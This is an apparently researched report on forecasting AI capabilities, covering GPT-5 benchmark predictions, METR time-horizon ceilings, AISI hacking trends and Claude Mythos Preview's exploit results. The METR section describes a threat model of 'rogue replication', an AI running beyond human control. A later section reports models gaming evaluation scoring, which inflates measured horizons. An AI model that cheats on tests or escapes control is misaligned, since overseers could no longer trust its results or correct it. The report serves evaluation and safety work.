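Memory of published results can't explain much of GPT-5's accuracy. Its error was almost the same for results published after its training data ended (14.8 points) as for older ones (14.7). When Park and colleagues let it use its built-in web search, about 70% of the source papers became identifiable, so they switched to a search tool that blocked those papers. With that tool, the error on the older results fell only to 14.0. In September 2025, they collected 79 results from new papers and had GPT-5 predict them before outside search engines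 had indexed the papers. The error was 15.0 points without search and 14.1 with it. But the descriptions GPT-5 was given came from finished papers, and a real benchmark proposal would probably be vaguer.

The human comparison was only a pilot, in which seven doctoral students made 20 predictions each, with two or three minutes per prediction and without looking anything up. They missed by 19.6 points on average, barely better than the 21.7 points they would have missed by if they had always guessed the mean score. GPT-5 did better on the same items. The pilot is weak evidence of how well an experienced evaluator with a day to spend would do.

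Park and colleagues also examined GPT-5's 100 largest prediction errors. In 34, GPT-5 predicted a score too close to that of random guessing, often on tasks where it isn't clear what random guessing would score. In 32, it underestimated how much mistakes compound when a task takes several steps. In another 22, its prediction relied on general ability carrying over to an unusual task.

Ignoring compounding makes a forecast too high, while staying too close to chance usually makes it too low. An underestimate is more dangerous for safety than an overestimate, which errs on the side of caution. Because the errors go in opposite directions, a safety team couldn't correct both by adding the same amount to every forecast.

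### What a 14-point error means for a threshold

Suppose a developer will apply stronger safeguards to any model that scores at least 60% on some test, and a forecaster whose predictions miss by 14 points on average predicts 50%. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, their standard deviation is about 17.5 points, and the model has a 28% chance of reaching 60%.

The table shows how far below the threshold the prediction must be for a given level of confidence. The last column uses a Laplace distribution, which has the same average error but produces very large errors more often.

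| Confidence that the model stays below | Margin, normal errors | Margin, more large misses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 95% | 28.9 points | 32.2 points |
| 99% | 40.8 points | 54.8 points |

The forecaster would have to predict a score of about 31% or less to be 95% confident that the actual score will stay below 60%. The cutoff for 99% confidence depends heavily on how common very large errors are, which can't be worked out from an average.

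These margins are probably too small for a new model, because GPT-5's errors were measured on predictions about models described in its training data. The margins are also right only if forecasts are too high as often as they are too low. If forecasts of new models tend to be too low, as human forecasts of several language-model benchmarks were, the margin should be increased by the size of that bias.

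GPT-5's own confidence helps a little in identifying its more accurate predictions. With search, it was more than 50% confident in its predictions for 23 of the 79 new results, and those predictions were off by 9.3 points on average. Using only those predictions would cut the 95% margin to about 19 points, though 23 results are too few to rely on. GPT-5 was also much better than chance at telling which of two parts of the same benchmark would be harder, so its forecasts could help an evaluator decide which tests to build first.

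### Predicting which idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) studied the easier task of predicting which of two research ideas would do better. They took pairs of methods from the same conference paper, such as two ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and described each without its results. The correct answer was the method that won on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. It chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

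Wen and colleagues report that models without this fine-tuning did no better than chance, but their scoring makes that hard to judge. They asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%. GPT-4.1's score of about 51% before fine-tuning could therefore reflect some skill, partly hidden by its sensitivity to the order of the ideas.

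They also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 harder pairs on language-model topics, with five people judging each pair.

| Forecaster | Correct out of 45 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with search | 29 | 64.4% |
| Best researcher on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
| Majority vote of five researchers | 22 | 48.9% |

The paper calls this a large margin, but it is a difference of only seven pairs. The evidence is stronger that the experts found the task difficult, since their majority vote did no better than chance.

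A further test used 33 pairs from unpublished projects, so the system could not have read the answers. It got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each pair compared a new idea with its baseline, so always picking the baseline might have scored well if most of the new ideas failed.

The closest thing to a replication is a study by Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built a new set of 11,488 pairs of ideas and fine-tuned a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. It scored 77.1% on their main test, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. However, the training and test ideas came from the same years, so this test doesn't show whether the model can predict later research from earlier research.

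On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, the best of the small models scored 67.5%. On newer benchmarks from fields other than language, such as speech synthesis, none of them scored above 49.1%, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Mule and colleagues used the same strict scoring, under which random answers score 25%, so even these results are well above chance. Fine-tuning on past results clearly helps, but much of the small models' advantage over GPT-5 disappeared on the newer benchmarks.

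Even a perfect system of this kind would predict only which of two methods is better, not how capable a model trained with the better one will be.

### Predicting a training run from its beginning

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models can predict the rest of a training run from its first 20%. They collected 682 real language-model training runs: 150 each from pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 232 shared on Hugging Face by individual users and organisations. They gave the forecaster the start of the loss or reward curve, the settings, a description and parts of the code, and asked it to predict the loss or reward at eight later points. They compared eleven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with statistical methods but not with people.

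The baseline repeats the last value the forecaster saw. For each run, Zhao and colleagues divide the forecast's average error by the baseline's, and then combine these ratios across runs with a geometric mean, R. The skill score is

S = 1 − R

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, repeating the last value scores 0, and a forecast that does worse than that scores below 0. If repeating the last value has an error of 0.30 and the forecast has an error of 0.10, the skill score is 1 − 0.10/0.30, or about 0.67.

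| Runs | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Shared on Hugging Face | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Single runs of research agents | −0.05 | −0.08 |

The best language models predicted training runs clearly better than assuming that each run would stay at its last recorded value. On smooth pre-training curves, they were hardly better than a curve-fitting method that had no information about the experiment, but their advantage was larger on noisy reward curves. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, even the best monitor detected only 41% of failing runs in advance.

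The strongest evidence that the models' forecasts reflect some knowledge of training comes from 72 small runs that Zhao and colleagues trained themselves. In some runs, they froze or unfroze part of the model after the last point on the curve shown to the forecaster. When given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the better run in all 36 main pairs, whether the change helped or hurt. Without the description, it was right about half the time. The effects were large and all came from one kind of change, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol could judge a subtle or unfamiliar change.

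When predicting single runs of research agents, no forecaster was reliably more accurate than simply assuming the score would stay at its last value. Research agents are AI systems that repeatedly modify a solution and keep the best version. The score being predicted is the best so far, so it stays flat for long stretches and occasionally jumps. On runs where the score never rose again, GPT-5.6 Sol still predicted a gain in 81% of its answers and Claude Opus 5 in 85%, compared with 25% for the curve-fitting method.

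Some of those mistakes are unavoidable. A forecaster who correctly sees a 60% chance of a jump should predict one, and will be wrong 40% of the time. Looking only at runs that stayed flat selects those errors. But the curve-fitting method made the same mistake far less often, so the language models do seem to predict progress too often. The skill scores leave these runs out because repeating the last value gives zero error on them, and the score divides by that error. The −0.05 in the table therefore overstates forecasting skill.

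The language models did better when they saw all the runs on a task together. Their ranking of tasks by how much the typical run would still improve had a correlation of about 0.7 with the true ranking. Such rankings could help a laboratory decide where to use computing time. For safety, though, the best run is often what matters, and the models did not reliably predict its score better than a forecast that simply used the current best score.

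### General questions about the world

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about subjects such as economics and conflict. The institute's earlier post *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Its later *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, so parity seems to have come a few months before the central estimate.

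But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so they and the AI systems answered different questions, and the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It reports that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its client work, but admits that its sample is small. According to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, AI systems on Metaculus were nearly as accurate as the crowd's forecast in May 2026 but still far behind professional forecasters.

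Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the AI systems can see the market price. An analysis called *The copier line* found that no entry demonstrably beat the price it was shown, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. Many of the other questions are about future values in a long data series, such as a share price. A new model's score on a dangerous-capability test usually has neither a market price nor a long history, and it depends on training details that only the developer knows.

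In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress even more than the AI experts did. An AI system that only matched their judgement on such questions would badly underestimate new models.

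## How well have evaluators' projections from trends held up?

Evaluators' ceilings have held up better than their central projections. In November 2025, METR set a ceiling on the time horizons that OpenAI's models would reach by April 2026, and every OpenAI model it measured in that period reached about half the ceiling or less. An Anthropic model probably exceeded it. Central projections have tended to be too low. Time horizons grew faster after March 2025 than METR's main trend implied, and in spring 2026 two models far exceeded both trends that the UK government's testers had fitted to hacking tasks. By then the tests had few tasks hard enough for the best models, so the size of the latest errors is uncertain.

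### A ceiling for OpenAI's models

The ceiling comes from METR's November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR wanted to know whether six more months of development at OpenAI could lead to AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, or to "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources to run without human control. Either could happen inside the company before a release, so METR needed an upper bound on the capabilities of models it had not seen.

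METR first tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 tasks, mostly in software. The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5, released three months earlier, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The new result fell between the predictions of two trends METR had published, one with horizons doubling every seven months and the other with horizons doubling every four months.

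METR then used a bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on many random resamples of the data to show how much the result could vary. Each resample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's past models and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR dated that horizon 60 days earlier than the model's release, because OpenAI might already have been using an equally capable model internally. It then extended the horizon forward at the resampled growth rate. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only one resample in 40 exceeded. For April 2026, that was 13 hours 25 minutes.

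The ceiling is nearly five times the measured horizon, but much of the gap reflects uncertainty about how capable the model already was. The projection covers about seven months of growth, including the 60-day shift. To reach the ceiling in that time, horizons would have to double every three months from the measured 2 hours 42 minutes, but only every 5.8 months from 5 hours 50 minutes, the top of the interval.

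METR believed most other ways of extrapolating the trend would give an upper bound below 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as a higher ceiling. It judged that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would not be capable enough to pose either danger. Such a model would still fail about half the time on tasks such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing with it. METR also expected agents to do worse in messy real settings than on its tests, partly because its early-2025 trial had found little or no productivity gain for experienced programmers using AI.

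### What the ceiling assumed

The ceiling applies only if the trend continues. METR warned that an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or a very large increase in computing power could break the trend, but did not estimate how likely that was, so the 97.5th percentile doesn't mean a 97.5% chance of staying below 13 hours 25 minutes. If there were a 10% chance of a trend break, and any break would take OpenAI past the ceiling, the total chance of passing it would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.025, or about 12%. That is about five times the 2.5% chance within METR's model.

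The growth rates came only from OpenAI's models. METR also relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, which said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, had shared any technique known to improve results drastically, and saw nothing in METR's measurements inconsistent with the growth in OpenAI's computing power. METR chose the 60-day shift before OpenAI had told it anything about the matter, but later used confidential information from OpenAI to support the 20-hour ceiling, so outsiders can't check that step.

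The November report fixed a flaw in METR's earlier assessment of GPT-5. METR had concluded that further "incremental" development would be low-risk, and had defined incremental as an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. Any larger improvement would not count as incremental, so fast progress could never prove the assessment wrong. METR acknowledged the circularity and switched to a fixed period of six months.

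### How the ceiling did

Between February and April 2026, METR added three later OpenAI models to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it measures new models. The table compares them with the two strongest Anthropic models of the period.

| Model | Developer | 50% time horizon | Against 13 h 25 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 6.6 hours | Below |
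| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 6.5 hours | Below |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 5.7 hours | Below |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first published figure | Anthropic | 14.5 hours | Above |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected figure | Anthropic | 12.0 hours | Below |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Anthropic | At least 16 hours | Probably above |

METR's projected ceiling held for the OpenAI models METR measured. The figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex predate a March correction that lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, so the true margin below the ceiling may be slightly larger. But one success is weak evidence that the ceiling was well calibrated, since a much worse one would also hold most of the time.

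The comparison may also be missing OpenAI's strongest model of the period. In May 2026, METR listed GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no time horizon. GPT-5.5 was released before the six months ended, and British testers found that it was far above trend on hacking tasks.

A correction to the analysis can change the verdict, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's first published horizon was above the ceiling, but less than two weeks later METR fixed a statistical mistake, and the new figure was below the ceiling.

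Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is harder to judge. Its interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so it could have been below the 13-hour ceiling or far above the 20-hour one. Either way, it doesn't count as a miss for METR, because METR's ceiling covered only OpenAI. The ceiling would probably have been wrong within five months if applied to the whole industry.

The ceiling also came from version 1.0 of the test, while all the later measurements came from version 1.1, which METR introduced in January 2026 with 228 tasks instead of 170. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentages would put it between 14.9 and 20.8 hours. OpenAI's models would then be further below the ceiling, and the "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview would fall inside that range.

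METR also expected the 80% time horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon unless models became much more robust. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. METR had erred on the side of caution by overestimating how reliable the best models would be on long tasks.

### Which part of the past to extend

Much of the disagreement between projections comes from how far back each one looks. The seven-month doubling time comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which METR researchers introduced the time-horizon measure and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. In a later note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper. A seven-month doubling time would have produced 2.4-fold growth over that period and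 a four-month doubling time 4.8-fold, so even the faster trend was somewhat too slow.

METR later published doubling times for three starting dates. The last column of the table below shows the best horizon each doubling time implies for the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Each projection extends from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about four and a half months earlier with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

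| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Projection for 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 8.6 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 10.8 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 15.2 hours |

A 16-hour horizon would be nearly twice the value expected from the longest trend, and so would look like a trend break, but it would almost exactly match the value expected from the shortest. METR's condition that there be "no trend break" is therefore hard to apply unless the evaluator specifies the trend in advance.

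A short window picks up a real acceleration sooner, but it gives a noisier estimate of the growth rate. If models come out at regular intervals and each measurement is equally noisy, halving the window makes the uncertainty in the growth rate about 2.8 times as large. There are fewer points and they are closer together in time, so an error in any one of them changes the slope of the fitted line more. METR's newer series has only 11 record-setting models in total.

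Each point can depend on a handful of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks in the original test took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the best models of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but on none lasting two to four. METR's fitted curve put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes. One or two more successes on the longer tasks could have changed that estimate noticeably.

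Recent growth may also have a temporary cause. *METR Time Horizons* puts the current pace at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but projects that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. Its reasoning is that developers have been expanding reinforcement learning from a small base and can't keep increasing its share of their computing budget once that share is large. A forecaster who accepts this would use the recent trend for the next few months and a slower one after that, but the data so far don't show when to switch.

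### The UK institute's trend for hacking tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, has had the same problem with cybersecurity. According to CyberScoop, AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that models complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months.

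The first estimate implies growth of 2.8 times over a year, and the second 5.9 times. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" both trends, which implied growth of only about 1.5 and 2.1 times from November to April.

AISI says it is unclear whether the two models mark the start of a faster trend. Two models released within weeks of each other are weak evidence about a growth rate, especially if both benefited from the same recent advance. AISI also made its February estimate internally and published it alongside the results that contradicted it, so readers have to trust AISI that the estimate came first. The same is true of OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4.

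The individual results suggest how large the jump was. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level "capture the flag" problems, in which a model must break into a system and find hidden text. No model had completed a problem at that level before April 2025.

AISI also ran a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. That 38% increase is much less dramatic than the change from no complete attacks to three. As with exact-match scoring on arithmetic, a forecaster who had tracked only complete attacks would have had no trend to extend.

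Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes results that came after the first report. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version had never done. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

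Ten attempts per version are too few for a precise comparison. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer version would still have at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of a real improvement, because the earlier version got stuck before it reached the industrial part of that test.

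Scores also depend on how much computing power a model can use. AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the network simulations, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so its scores are lower bounds on what it could do with more tokens. A projection of cyber capability has to assume some token limit, and a determined attacker might use more than the testers did.

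### Guessing a single model's horizon

METR usually takes at least a week or two to test a model and sometimes publishes the result long after release, so outsiders have time to make their own predictions. In February 2026, one independent forecaster predicted METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

The forecaster combined public scores on ten difficult benchmarks into a single measure of capability, adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty, and then converted that measure into a time horizon using a line fitted to eight earlier models. The line's estimates matched the known horizons of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 very closely. The forecaster also polled followers on social media, and adjusted the line's estimate by judgement to get a personal guess.

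| Model | Average of the poll | Forecaster's guess | METR's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 hours | 8.7 hours | 14.5 hours, later corrected to 12.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.7 hours | 8.25 hours | 6.5 hours |

The poll's prediction was too low for Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon was about 1.5 times the predicted one, and too high for GPT-5.3-Codex. The poll also ranked the two models in the wrong order. The forecaster's guesses were closer and in the right order, but they were almost equal, while Claude Opus 4.6's corrected horizon was nearly twice that of GPT-5.3-Codex.

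The formula's estimates depended heavily on which benchmark scores were included. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was far above the poll, mainly because the model had done extremely well on one benchmark of abstract puzzles. The forecaster suspected that developers publish the scores that make their models look good, and lowered the estimate. Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, and adding them changed the formula's difficulty ratings for two of the benchmarks. The new estimates put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro first at 11 hours. METR later measured Gemini 3.1 Pro at 5 hours 50 minutes, about half the prediction.

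These errors are no larger than the uncertainty in METR's measurement, since its wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes every prediction made for that model. In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that the model's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if only the private tasks are counted. The poll's 7.9 hours would have been a very good forecast by that measure.

The models' ranking is easier to judge than their exact horizons. Most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the test, and all models are tested on the same tasks, so an unrepresentative selection tends to raise or lower their horizons together.

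### When a test runs out of hard tasks

The formula METR uses to calculate a time horizon shows why the figures become unreliable for the strongest models. METR models the chance that a model succeeds at a task as

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and σ is a sigmoid. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures.

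For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope of about 0.6. The formula then gives these chances of success.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

No task in the test takes longer than 30 hours, so the data stop before the model's predicted success has fallen very far. Results on easy tasks therefore strongly affect where the curve crosses 50%. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed record was strictly better than the real one. Without the occasional failures on very short tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

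METR tried other reasonable changes too, and most of them lowered the figure.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As published after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Only private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Only private tasks, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public machine-learning tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine. The adjustment for task lengths is much more speculative. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. About one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are also the most likely to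 have had their lengths overestimated, which inflates the horizons of models that succeed at them. METR stresses that it doesn't know how large this effect is.

METR had checked for this problem in November 2025. It calculated the horizon of an imaginary model that matched the best result any model had achieved on each task. That horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that seemed faulty. METR concluded that the test could still measure GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was under three hours. But the projected ceiling of 13 hours 25 minutes was already near the limit of what METR had shown the test could measure.

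Models reached that limit within months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, described the newly expanded test as "nearly saturated". In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The test therefore could not show whether a model had passed METR's own 20-hour ceiling.

Longer tasks are slow to make because someone has to design them and find experts willing to spend days on each. METR and Epoch AI built a set of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, but models could do some of them before the set was finished.

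How cheating is scored also matters more as a test runs out of hard tasks. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR counts these attempts as failures, and the table shows the results if these attempts count as successes.

| Model | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating counts as success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | About 2 h 45 min | About 3 h 48 min | 1.4 |
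| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | About 13 hours | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | More than 270 hours | At least 24 |

The 13-hour figure for GPT-5.4 needs caution because it comes from an AI-generated news item, Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*. It would put GPT-5.4 just under METR's ceiling instead of far below it. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, are from eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). When a model fails only a few tasks, its estimated horizon is limited only by those failures, and counting some of them as successes can raise the estimate to almost any value. More frequent cheating would also raise the ratio, and the horizons alone aren't enough to tell the two causes apart.

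AISI expects a similar problem with its hacking tests. Its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI says such networks will soon be so easy that they won't separate the best models or show a trend. It plans to build defended networks. Results on these should better reflect real attacks but won't be comparable with the old results, so AISI will need to test several models before it has a new trend to project.

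## What did developers expect of their own models, and what did testing show?

Developers rarely record their expectations of a new model in a form that anyone can check against test results. Anthropic saw signs during training that Claude Mythos Preview would be strong in general, but says it discovered the jump in the model's hacking skills in testing. OpenAI announced that coming models would reach its "High" danger level in biology and later prepared for models to reach that level in cybersecurity. It then assigned models that level as a precaution, so the classification doesn't show that they had reached it. Accounts of models that disappointed their developers come mostly from unnamed sources quoted in the press.

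### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it offered the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software. It restricted access mainly because the model was good at finding software flaws and building exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," Anthropic wrote in a note quoted in The Indian Express' *Mythos shock*. It attributed these capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

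Developers may expect a skill even if they didn't train a model for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model mentions "early indications" during training that its general capabilities would be very strong. These worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use an early version widely. Staff got access on 24 February. This is good evidence that Anthropic expected something unusual, because it acted on the expectation at the time. But the passage gives no predicted score and doesn't mention hacking.

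The other account of what people thought is retrospective. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous skills, told Bloomberg that the team knew the model was different "within hours" of getting it, according to Futurism's *Myth or Legend?*. We can't tell from this what the team had expected beforehand.

Outsiders had less information. In March, Anthropic said that its best public model, Claude Opus 4.6, was "currently far better" at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was true of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's staff had by then been using an early version of Mythos Preview for at least several days. Anyone who used the March statement to predict the next model's abilities would have been badly wrong within weeks.

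### How large the jump was

The best-known comparison tests whether models can turn flaws in part of an old version of the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. If those 181 successes came from the 250 attempts Anthropic describes in its formal version of the test, Mythos Preview's success rate was 72%. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* gives the same rate for Mythos Preview and a rate below 1% for Opus 4.6.

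The test makes the improvement look broader than it was. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, which the model could find from many starting points, so a model that learns to exploit one of them can succeed in most of the 250 attempts. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview usually made only partial progress. Over both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The test also left out several of the browser's defences, so the exploits would not have taken over a real user's computer.

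Harder tests with more varied tasks appeared after the announcement. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report Mythos Preview's results on them in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, though university researchers led the development of the two benchmarks in the table, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. CyberGym, an older benchmark, tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws.

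| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, share of attempts | Under 1% | 72% |
| ExploitBench, full control achieved (41 flaws) | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym, intended flaw exploited (898 flaws) | 15 | 157 |
| CyberGym, share reproduced | 67%, later revised to 74% | 83% |

Mythos Preview led on every test, but by very different amounts. Its lead on ExploitGym shrinks from about ten times to six if successes that used a different flaw also count. Its lead on CyberGym is only 9 points with the revised figure, partly because the test may leave little room for higher scores. Even a perfect forecast of the CyberGym score would have given little indication of the ExploitBench result.

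In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, an outside group, combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The UK's AI Security Institute had also found both models well above its own trends.

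Some of the public disagreement about Mythos Preview arose because people were discussing different versions of it. An early version was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better. A prediction about "Mythos Preview" could therefore be right for one version and wrong for the other.

The evidence for a jump in finding software flaws is weaker than the evidence for a jump in exploiting them. Among 21 notable organisations that Epoch AI examined, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had pledged up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

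### Anthropic's capability index

Anthropic checked for a break in its own trend with an index that combines many benchmarks. The index adapts one developed by Epoch AI and uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In its usual form,

score = σ(a(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is a sigmoid. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Since C and D are on the same scale, Anthropic can compare models that took different tests, as long as enough tests overlap.

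The method works poorly for a model that answers nearly every question correctly. In the formula, the difference in capability between scores of 98% and 99% is as large as the difference between 50% and 67%. One wrongly marked question can therefore shift the estimate a lot. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its position on the index is much less certain than earlier models' positions.

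Anthropic fitted one straight line to its record-setting models up to a chosen date and another to those after it, then divided the second slope by the first. It did this for the release dates of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8.

The upper figure comes from putting the break at Opus 4.6, which leaves Mythos Preview as the only later model, so the slope after the break depends heavily on release dates. Suppose a developer's models have been gaining 16 points a year, and a new one is 8 points better than its predecessor. If it comes out two months after that predecessor, the new slope is 48 points a year and the ratio of new slope to old is 3. Releasing the same model two months later would reduce the slope to 24 and the ratio to 1.5.

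A model's distance from the earlier trend line is a better measure, because it doesn't infer a growth rate from a single gap. Anthropic reported this distance in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which it announced nine days after Mythos Preview. Anthropic fitted the line to eight models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of growth at that rate. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, or just under one month of growth. Anthropic considers the Opus 4.7 distance within the normal error of the trend.

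The old line therefore predicted Opus 4.7 well but Mythos Preview poorly, with an estimate that was too low. Someone who had treated Mythos Preview as typical of new models would have overestimated Opus 4.7 by more than 4 points.

One possible reason is that Mythos Preview is much larger than Opus 4.6, and a trend line fitted to smaller models should underestimate a much larger one. Anthropic charged five times as much for Mythos Preview, and a leaked draft announcement described it as large and expensive to run. Anthropic itself credits particular advances by its human researchers. It says it confirmed in interviews that AI had given them no significant help, but it keeps the details secret and admits that this is the evidence it is least able to support in public.

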